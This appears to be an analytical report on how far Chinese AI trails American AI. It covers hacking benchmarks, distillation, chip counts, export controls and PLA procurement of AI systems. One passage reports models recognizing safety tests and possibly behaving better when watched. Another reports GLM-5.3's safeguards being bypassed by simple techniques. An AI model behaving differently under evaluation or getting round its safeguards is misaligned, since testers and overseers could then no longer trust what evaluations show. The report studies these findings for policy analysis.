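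Epoch's most recent estimate covers only hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, a lag of four months, and to Opus 4.5 on other work, a lag of seven months.

DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, puts V4 about three to six months behind the leading models. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated a gap of about eight months. Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, and the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

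Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) gives the gap in Stanford University's AI Index as 2.7 per cent and calls it near parity, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a figure of around 3 per cent. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, the best American model of December 2025 scored only 11 or 12 per cent more than OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024, despite 15 months of rapid progress between them.

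### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

British and American testers jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, with a stated error of less than one point. GLM-5.2's two scores differ by more than that error, which does not cover changes in how testers run a model.

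Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, which is to run any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also tried Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one out of ten attempts. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

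Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 September CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

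Other testers' results support the main finding about ability. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because these results come from separate tests, they corroborate one another better than assessments from governments that share intelligence do.

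### Leaked questions and borrowed skills

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench.

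Leakage may account for part of that difference. But PortBench is also harder, and harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores. The gap with Opus 4.8 grows much less, from 12 points to 19. American models may also have been trained on the public questions.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, included in its written reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This is a bigger problem for tests of safety than for tests of skill, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, but the suspicion doesn't give it the skill to write a working attack.

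Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes a score harder to interpret even when it is accurate, because the new model tends to do best on the kinds of work those answers cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 did poorly at attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a data-analysis company, suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer a request for comment.

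In their joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make a broader accusation. They write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. Account records can show that a company collected the answers. It is harder to determine how much its model gained from them, because the developer also did its own research and no benchmark separates the gains from each.

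An officer who uses GLM-5.3 to search for software flaws gets the same help wherever the model's skill came from. But the origin matters a great deal when the measurement is used for a forecast, because a distilled model necessarily appears after the model it copies. Some of the measured lag may therefore reflect the time copying takes rather than the distance between Chinese and American research.

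### Missing models and missing military tasks

A comparison also depends on which models are available. GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind the leader on ExploitBench when Mythos Preview was included and 19 points behind when it was not. American and Chinese companies may both have stronger unreleased models, and the supply of chips limits what Chinese companies can train and offer to customers. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the real gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop the next generation of models faster.

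CAISI's formula gives each model a single overall score, so strong mathematics can offset weak hacking. None of its benchmarks tests whether a model can find a ship in a radar image or keep working when an enemy jams its communications, and the PLA would often use specialized software for such jobs. Hacking is the main skill the benchmarks test that is itself a military task.

In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to judge military usefulness more directly. In a report that the Chinese business site Huxiu published in abridged translation, the center puts Chinese AI three to 12 months behind. It considers the best Chinese models good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but says their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide deployment. Its evidence that the models are good enough includes scores of 50 to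 56 per cent on a software benchmark, but skill at repairing code is at best an indirect sign of skill at planning an operation. Power use and speed may also matter more to a unit in the field than a five-point difference in test scores. In its introduction, Huxiu warns readers that the report reflects an American agenda and not objective fact.

### Competing on price and reach

A seven-month lag is a serious handicap if the competition depends on having the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are also pursuing other goals, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Two of these goals are low prices and industrial use. The Center for a New American Security found Chinese models selling on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of comparable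 American ones. The same report found Chinese models entering manufacturing, energy and car-making.

On this view, a model that is good enough, cheap and easy to modify can be more useful to a factory than the world's best model. The same reasoning applies to an army that needs software for thousands of vehicles and offices. But a weaker model may need more attempts to finish a job, so a low price per word does not guarantee a low total cost. CAISI counted cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses in 2025. Open release does not ensure popularity either. Users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek R1 in its first month.

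The House committees accept much of the case about cost and conclude that China's open release of models is a deliberate strategy to make users dependent. As evidence they cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source system with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who said the approach combines cheap technology exports with ties that make customers reluctant to leave. Many Chinese developers lose money and rely on state investors and subsidized computing. The committees also gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy. Much of this use is hard to trace because developers can adapt and rename a model before they build it into a product.

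That evidence shows what Beijing wants from open models more clearly than it shows why companies release them. Regardless of what the State Council says, a firm that cannot match OpenAI's reputation or computing power has good commercial reasons to release its model weights for free.

The committees also warn that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in hacking. They cite the finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which was then about five months old. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is close to that, and both figures come from models that anyone could examine. Outsiders have less evidence about whether the PLA uses Zhipu's products.

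### What export restrictions would do to testing

If Beijing's proposed export rules for its most advanced models covered published weights, CAISI could no longer download the newest models and run them on its own servers. Running a model there lets CAISI repeat a test as often as it likes, check that the model has not changed between runs, and keep its private questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the next model on them.

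If a Chinese company still let foreigners use a model over the internet, it would see every question and could limit the number of requests, block an account that looked like a government tester's, or supply a different version of the model. Testers have already faced milder limits. When they assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and its hosting setup restricted them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

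Developers already control when they release a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A legal restriction could make such a delay permanent. Outsiders would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would reflect current Chinese capabilities less accurately each month, and companies' benchmark claims would be much harder to check.

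Restricting foreign access to Chinese models would push foreign customers towards other suppliers and undo some of the influence that the State Council wants, so Beijing has reasons to hesitate. As a compromise, it might keep only the strongest models at home and let companies continue to publish older or smaller ones. Foreign testers would still have plenty of Chinese models to run, but the lag they measured would be longer than the real one.

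## Counting chips and computing power

If Beijing did stop companies from publishing their best models, outsiders could still estimate how many AI chips China has. Data and algorithms can be emailed across a border, but compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, comes from hardware that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Few firms make the best chips, and analysts can learn a lot by following just one American manufacturer, Nvidia. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, puts Nvidia's share of the AI data-centre market at roughly 85 per cent.

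A chip count also helps show what a country could do with AI. Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, so a developer with fewer chips must train a smaller model or wait longer. Running the finished model also takes chips, and the number needed grows as more people use it.

### From wafers and watts to a total

Analysts can estimate the number of chips from factory output. Manufacturers print chips on round silicon wafers. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer has room for 80 large AI chips, and 40 per cent of the chips work. The plant would make 320,000 working chips a month, or 160,000 if only 20 per cent worked. Chipmakers keep this percentage, called the yield, secret, so it is often the least certain number in the calculation. Each working chip also needs fast memory beside it, so a memory shortage can limit the number of finished products.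 Some products join two pieces of silicon in one package, and an analyst who mistakes each piece for a product will count these products twice.

Customs data cover China's imports of chips, memory and chipmaking machines. But they group goods into broad categories, so a chip inside a server may be counted as part of a computer. They also miss smuggling, in which intermediaries in other countries buy restricted chips and pass them on to China.

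Company accounts report revenue, so estimating the number of chips sold requires assuming an average price. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, in China in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 80,000 chips at an average price of $30,000, or 60,000 at $40,000.

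Satellite images of data centres provide a fourth estimate. Analysts look at the cooling equipment and electrical substations, work out how much power the site can use, and divide by the power each chip needs. They can't see whether the racks inside are full.

These methods often count the same chip more than once, since it may be listed in Nvidia's accounts and a customs record and also be housed in a photographed building. Analysts therefore use each method mainly to check the others, and add counts together only when they cover different chips.

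The last step is to convert different chips to a common unit, usually the H100, which performs about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. If there are n chips of a type and each performs r trillion such calculations a second, their total in H100 equivalents is

n × r / 989

Going by specifications, Nvidia's older A100 has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H100, and its newer B200 has about 2.3 times. Huawei's recent chips range from roughly a third to four-fifths of an H100, so a million of them could add the equivalent of about 300,000 to 800,000 H100s.

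Some members of Congress want officials to supply better numbers. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require reports for three years on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, including the chips' processing power.

### An example: 1.5 gigawatts

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who work with the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Electrical power is an inconvenient unit for studying AI, but a few assumptions are enough to convert it into a number of chips.

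The calculation assumes that each H100 needs 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, that each B200 needs 1.8, and that cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent. It needs three versions because it is unclear whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes those overheads, and the mix of chips is unknown.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 1.5 GW include cooling? | yes | yes | no |
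| Power left for servers | 1.15 GW | 1.15 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Type of chip | all H100 | half the power to each type | all B200 |
| Number of chips | 890,000 | 760,000 | 830,000 |
| H100 equivalents | 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 1.9 million |

The number of chips hardly changes between the low and high estimates, but their computing power doubles. A reasonable central estimate is 1.2 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 0.9 to 1.9 million. That range is too narrow if many of the chips are A100s, which do about half as much work as H100s for the same electricity. The starting figure is also an estimate, and it excludes Huawei's chips and the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

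A Reuters review of documents found much less. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) carries a Reuters report that cites the review, which found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. If $3 billion had all gone to chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought 100,000, about an eighth of the middle estimate. The findings are compatible because Reuters counted projects it could identify, whereas SemiAnalysis tried to estimate the total.

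### How far Chinese chips trail

The Reuters report also covers the November 2026 findings of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission found that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trail the best from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and that China is trying to evade American export controls to obtain the most advanced chips for "intelligentized warfare".

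According to Stan, the commission also found China behind in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software. Nvidia's CUDA software, which programmers use to run their code on its chips, is a particular obstacle. A Chinese laboratory that switches to Huawei chips may have to rewrite and retest programs that already work, so comparing calculations per second makes Huawei look more competitive than it is.

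The commission called the resulting gap in compute "substantial" and attributed most of it to export controls. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, have long argued that the controls give the Chinese market to local competitors and speed up their progress. Both may be right, over different periods. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforced strict controls and stopped licensing the H200, the American lead in 2027 would be 12 times instead of six. By 2030 it could be from five to 17 times, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, the lead would fall to between three and five times by 2030.

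Nvidia says the controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data-centre chips. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in a single quarter seemed to contradict that, but in November the company said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

### Chips that China uses but does not have

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia. It sends its program over the internet and downloads the result. Analysts who count only the chips inside China will miss this computing power, and those who count Malaysia's chips may attribute it to Malaysia. Rhodium Group avoids the problem by counting the computing power available to Chinese firms wherever it is.

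The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route in November 2026. BIS (2026) explained that its rule brings remote access into line with the existing restrictions on shipping chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that since 19 November, anyone who wants to supply advanced chips to a data centre has needed a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

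The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Washington sees a risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in America can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven South-East Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

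If the rule works, counts of the chips in China will be a better measure of the compute available to Chinese companies. Licence applications could also show American officials who rents what, although the public may never see them. The rule is weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how many customers have left foreign data centres or found a way round it.

### Restricted chips and the PLA

National totals do not show how many chips the armed forces have. To find out, analysts read purchase notices, the public documents in which PLA units ask for bids or name a winner. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for WireScreen, is the largest published search for Nvidia chips. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025.

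According to WireScreen's announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more than 540 of the records name a particular model of AI chip. The A100 appears in 177, the H100 in 58, the A800 in 70 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia adapted the A800 and H800 to earlier export limits. Requests for each chip continued after Washington restricted it. The buyers include the Rocket Force and the Aerospace Force, but the announcement does not connect their purchases to nuclear missiles or missile warning.

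PLA units could be this open because American law restricted exporting the chips, while Chinese law at the time did not forbid buying them, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* points out.

Costello concludes that the controls raised costs and caused failed tenders without ending access. The records support the claims about costs and tenders better than the claim that access continued. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but do not document delivery. Costello nonetheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA. Hundreds of records over six years make it very likely that many chips arrived, but they do not provide a reliable count.

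A case from October 2026 shows how small these purchases can be. The Reuters report *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has deep ties to the PLA and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence". *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the purchase notice covered two cards for 874,700 yuan, a little over $60,000 each, and did not confirm delivery or where the cards came from. Two H200s add nothing noticeable to a national total, but the purchase matters because the university found a willing supplier despite being on the American blacklist.

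Nvidia argues that the purchases are too small to justify the concern. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for every military purpose "with millions to spare". The largest contract that WireScreen describes, for a 474-node cluster at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, would have included about 3,800 chips if each node had eight. Rizzo therefore has a good case that these purchases were not meant for training a rival to the best American models.

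But many military jobs need far less. In January 2024 a cyber unit sought just four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Rizzo's claim about domestic chips also conflicts with the commission's finding that those chips fall short of the PLA's needs. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down the problem. The repeated requests for its chips suggest that some units preferred them, perhaps because their software already ran on CUDA.

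Renting chips makes military use harder to detect. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells time on other owners' chips. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the PLA sends its work there. The November rule targets data centres in third countries, so it does little about such rentals.

Stated purposes are also of limited help. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases of four A100s for a communications management platform at a state institute and of restricted networking equipment for medical AI. These purposes may well be accurate, but the same equipment could be used for other work the next day.

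### Chips for simulating nuclear explosions

The claim that most directly links chip purchases to nuclear weapons is that PLA units sought Nvidia chips for nuclear simulation. 吳 makes it in a Newtalk article about the USCC's annual report, which has a chapter on China's AI industry titled "Silicon to Sovereignty". 吳 attributes the claim to purchase records from 2019 to 2025, not to the USCC, and does not say who analysed them. The claim most likely comes from Costello's study, which covers the same years and most of the same chips.

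The claim seems to have become stronger as it was repeated. In June, The New York Times wrote that the buyers included units that work on nuclear explosive simulations. By November, 吳 had listed nuclear simulation among the uses of the chips. But a unit that simulates explosions may also need chips for ordinary engineering, staff training or a chatbot. WireScreen's announcement describes the password-cracking purchase in detail but does not mention nuclear simulation. The public evidence therefore supports the newspaper's narrower statement about the buyers.

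A nuclear laboratory can be expected to want fast computers. China held its last acknowledged nuclear test in 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year, although it has not ratified it. Because its designers can no longer explode a warhead to find out whether it works, they can instead calculate how the materials would move, heat up and react, and compare the results with measurements from earlier tests and from experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that the United States needs detailed simulation because a weapon's age or a change in how it is manufactured may affect its performance, and underground tests are no longer available to check.

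Most of this work is conventional physics simulation, not AI. The program follows equations that scientists have written, whereas an AI model learns patterns from examples. Both involve vast amounts of arithmetic that a chip like the A100 can do in parallel. But AI generally works well with 16-bit or shorter numbers, while physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which the A100 handles at no more than about a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed. A total in H100 equivalents is therefore a poor measure of a country's capacity to simulate weapons.

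Scientists can combine the two methods by training an AI model on the results of a slow simulation so that it gives quick approximate answers. China's weapon designers may do this, but a purchase notice for chips can't show whether they do. Better evidence would be a technical paper, a contract for the software or a description of the training data. Even that evidence would concern only the design and upkeep of warheads, not the use of AI in warning or launch decisions.

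The United States blacklisted the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, in 1997. midian182's TechSpot article, *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the academy had still obtained American hardware at least a dozen times. These purchases are more clearly connected to nuclear weapons than Costello's records are, because the buyer's main business is known, but here too the use of each chip is uncertain.

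A weaker allegation concerns computers in the United States. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Chinese universities involved with the PLA appeared to have credentials for the National Science Foundation's research supercomputers. *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests that the United States may therefore have paid for Chinese nuclear weapons research. Investigators would need logs of what the universities ran on these computers to support that claim.

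### What a chip count leaves out

The number of chips matters less if developers learn to do more with each one. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he knows how much compute the company has used. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he says public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, also said that public estimates were too high, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

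An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would need 69 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months. Those chips would provide about 1.6 to 3.3 per cent of the restricted Nvidia compute in the earlier example. China seems to have enough chips for many such training runs, so a shortage of chips alone is unlikely to explain why its models trail.

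DeepSeek used much less. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a late-2024 model, at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. Two thousand chips could complete that run in two months. The figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which also need chips.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the required compute is falling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the standard earlier estimate as about threefold a year, and its own as 16-fold to 60-fold for developers catching up with a level others have already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

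How much a compute gap matters depends heavily on the rate chosen. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a Chinese laboratory seven months behind needs about half the compute the American leader used. At sixfold it needs about a third, and at 60-fold less than a tenth. A sixfold American lead in chips could therefore be compatible with a lag of only a few months.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it to find better algorithms. They also need it to serve customers and to run large numbers of AI agents. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

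The post is about how falling compute requirements can make monitoring harder. Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on inspectors finding every computing site large enough to train a dangerous model. On the assumptions used earlier, 30,000 H100s need about 50 megawatts with cooling, and a site of that size is fairly conspicuous. If the compute needed for the same model fell sixfold in a year, 5,000 chips and about eight megawatts would be enough. Many ordinary data centres use that much power, so analysts would have little reason to pick out the site in satellite images.

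## What military purchase notices reveal

Military purchase notices can reveal what the PLA wants software to do, while a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what work its computers do. A PLA unit that wants outside firms to build software has to tell them what it is for, and many units do so on a public website. They post requests for proposal, which describe a need and invite bids, and later award notices, which name the winner and usually the price.

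CSET published its first large study of these documents in 2021. *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an essay by a member of the team, explains that the researchers started with 66,000 records from April to November 2020, including purchases of toilet paper and staplers. They identified about 350 contracts for AI equipment from 273 suppliers. More than a third of the contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. CSET's later collections are much larger, and the researchers now use language models to help read them.

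### From a posted notice to a row in a database

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They first searched for Chinese keywords such as "large model", "target recognition" and "swarm". They then classified each result twice, once by checking its title against a second keyword list and once by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini compare the notice with a written definition of "AI-related". They accepted the answer when the two methods agreed, and a person decided the rest. This produced 2,857 notices, a small fraction of what the PLA published in those two years.

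The definition is broad, covering anything that "may involve" AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection and labelling of data, but it leaves out medical systems. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "simulation". The 2,857 notices therefore include drones, virtual-reality equipment and data systems as well as language models. If the keyword search and GPT-4.1 mini both misclassify a notice, nobody is likely to catch the error.

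The model also extracted the project's title, the price, the winner and the losing bidders. The researchers then used company websites and business registrations to credit each subsidiary's contracts to its parent. For example, the seven contracts won by CETC's 54th Research Institute count towards CETC's total. This reduced the number of winning organisations from 1,747 to 1,560, and the number with at least two contracts from 439 to 338.

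The matching relies on what companies say about themselves. The researchers call a firm a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not report state ownership. Most writers shorten this to "private", but such a firm may still have ties to the state. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its eventual owners. iFlytek has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

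In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) applied much the same filter to requests for proposal from the same two years and found more than 9,000. They used GPT-4.1 mini to translate the requests into English, then read a large subset and referred back to the Chinese, which matters because some military-sounding words are ambiguous. *Mubiao* (目标), for instance, can mean a weapon's target or simply an object that a camera detects. The researchers did not count requests by use, because some were too vague and others covered several uses, so the study can't show what share of the PLA's AI requests is for targeting.

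### Who wins the contracts

The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 of the AI-related contracts and CETC won 90. The "Seven Sons" universities won 114 between them. Of the 15 most successful organisations, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

Of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, 243 were private firms. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. PIESAT, a listed satellite-data company, won a contract worth $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system. JOUAV, a drone maker in Sichuan, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment.

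State-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for private firms and $43.4 million for research institutions. The 40 state-owned companies (a count obtained by subtraction) took about 63 per cent of the known value, while the 243 private firms took 26 per cent. The average state contract was worth $747,340 and the average private one $170,048. These shares are approximate because roughly a quarter of all the notices give no price.

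Sun (2026) argues in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* that private firms, rather than the state's defence industry, deliver most of the military's AI. He cites a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, of hundreds of tenders that mention DeepSeek, in which private companies won the majority of the contracts. He is right about the number of contracts, but CSET's figures suggest that private firms did not win most of the contract value, and award notices don't record whether anything was delivered. The private share of winners may be even higher than Sun thinks. He treats the 338 organisations as all the winners, but another 1,222 won a single contract each, and CSET did not classify them.

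His explanation for the private firms' success is more persuasive. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so suppliers compete on how quickly they can adapt and install them. A small software company can often do that faster than a state conglomerate.

McFaul and colleagues question the idea that state-owned defence companies face little competition. In their data, these companies won 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, only slightly more than the 61 per cent for private firms and research institutions. This suggests competition, but the notices list only the three best bids, so many losing bidders are missing. State-owned companies also still enjoy protection in the market for major weapons.

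Some of the universities that won contracts would surprise anyone who relies on lists of military-linked institutions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates East China Normal University as low risk for defence ties, yet it won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which the institute does not list, won a contract for a prototype swarm navigation system.

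The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Their total value rose by an eighth. CSET lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, so it can't compare the full years.

### What the units ask for

The requests are often explicit. Several units wanted decision-support systems that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Another unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially drawn to such systems because it distrusts its own officers' judgement.

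Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Units wanted software that could combine images from satellites, drones and ground cameras, detect camouflaged objects, and help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter.

PLA units focused particularly on the sea. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and the units asked for AI that could recognize submarines from sonar recordings and help torpedoes home in on them. They also wanted predictions of water temperature at different depths. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold layers, so knowing where the layers are helps a sonar operator judge where a submarine could hide.

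Military units sought space algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, work out which way it is facing and detect unusual movements. One idea was for satellites in low orbits to watch those in higher ones. These requests were shorter than most, and the researchers often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. They included the doubtful cases, so the list probably overstates the use of AI in space.

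One unit asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The system would let operators replace the faces in a video or generate whole scenes with sound. Another unit asked for four different models to detect deepfakes. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The Pentagon had suggested that generative AI could help the PLA with propaganda, and these requests show that at least some units wanted to try it.

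Most requests had small budgets, many allowed only three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The 2,090 award notices that state a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would buy eight or nine H100 chips at $30,000 each. That is enough to adapt an existing model and have some officers try it, but not to build a targeting network for a war over Taiwan. Probasco and colleagues reasonably interpret many of the requests as experiments for which the PLA has modest expectations.

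Short deadlines let the PLA discard failures quickly. But many requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, which keeps out some of the newest AI firms.

### DeepSeek and its rivals on military networks

A later CSET paper, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes requests from 2025 that name particular models. One from August was for a DeepSeek system that would translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". In May a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

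*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes more examples from the House investigation of November 2026. In October 2024 one unit sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. In January 2026 another sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. A document from May required four families of Chinese models to work on an internal network with no internet connection, where they would help write software and build AI agents. A July notice concerned medical records, which CSET's definition would have excluded.

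Much of this is office work. The PLA seems to want language models for many of the same reasons as any other large bureaucracy, and for some plainly military ones.

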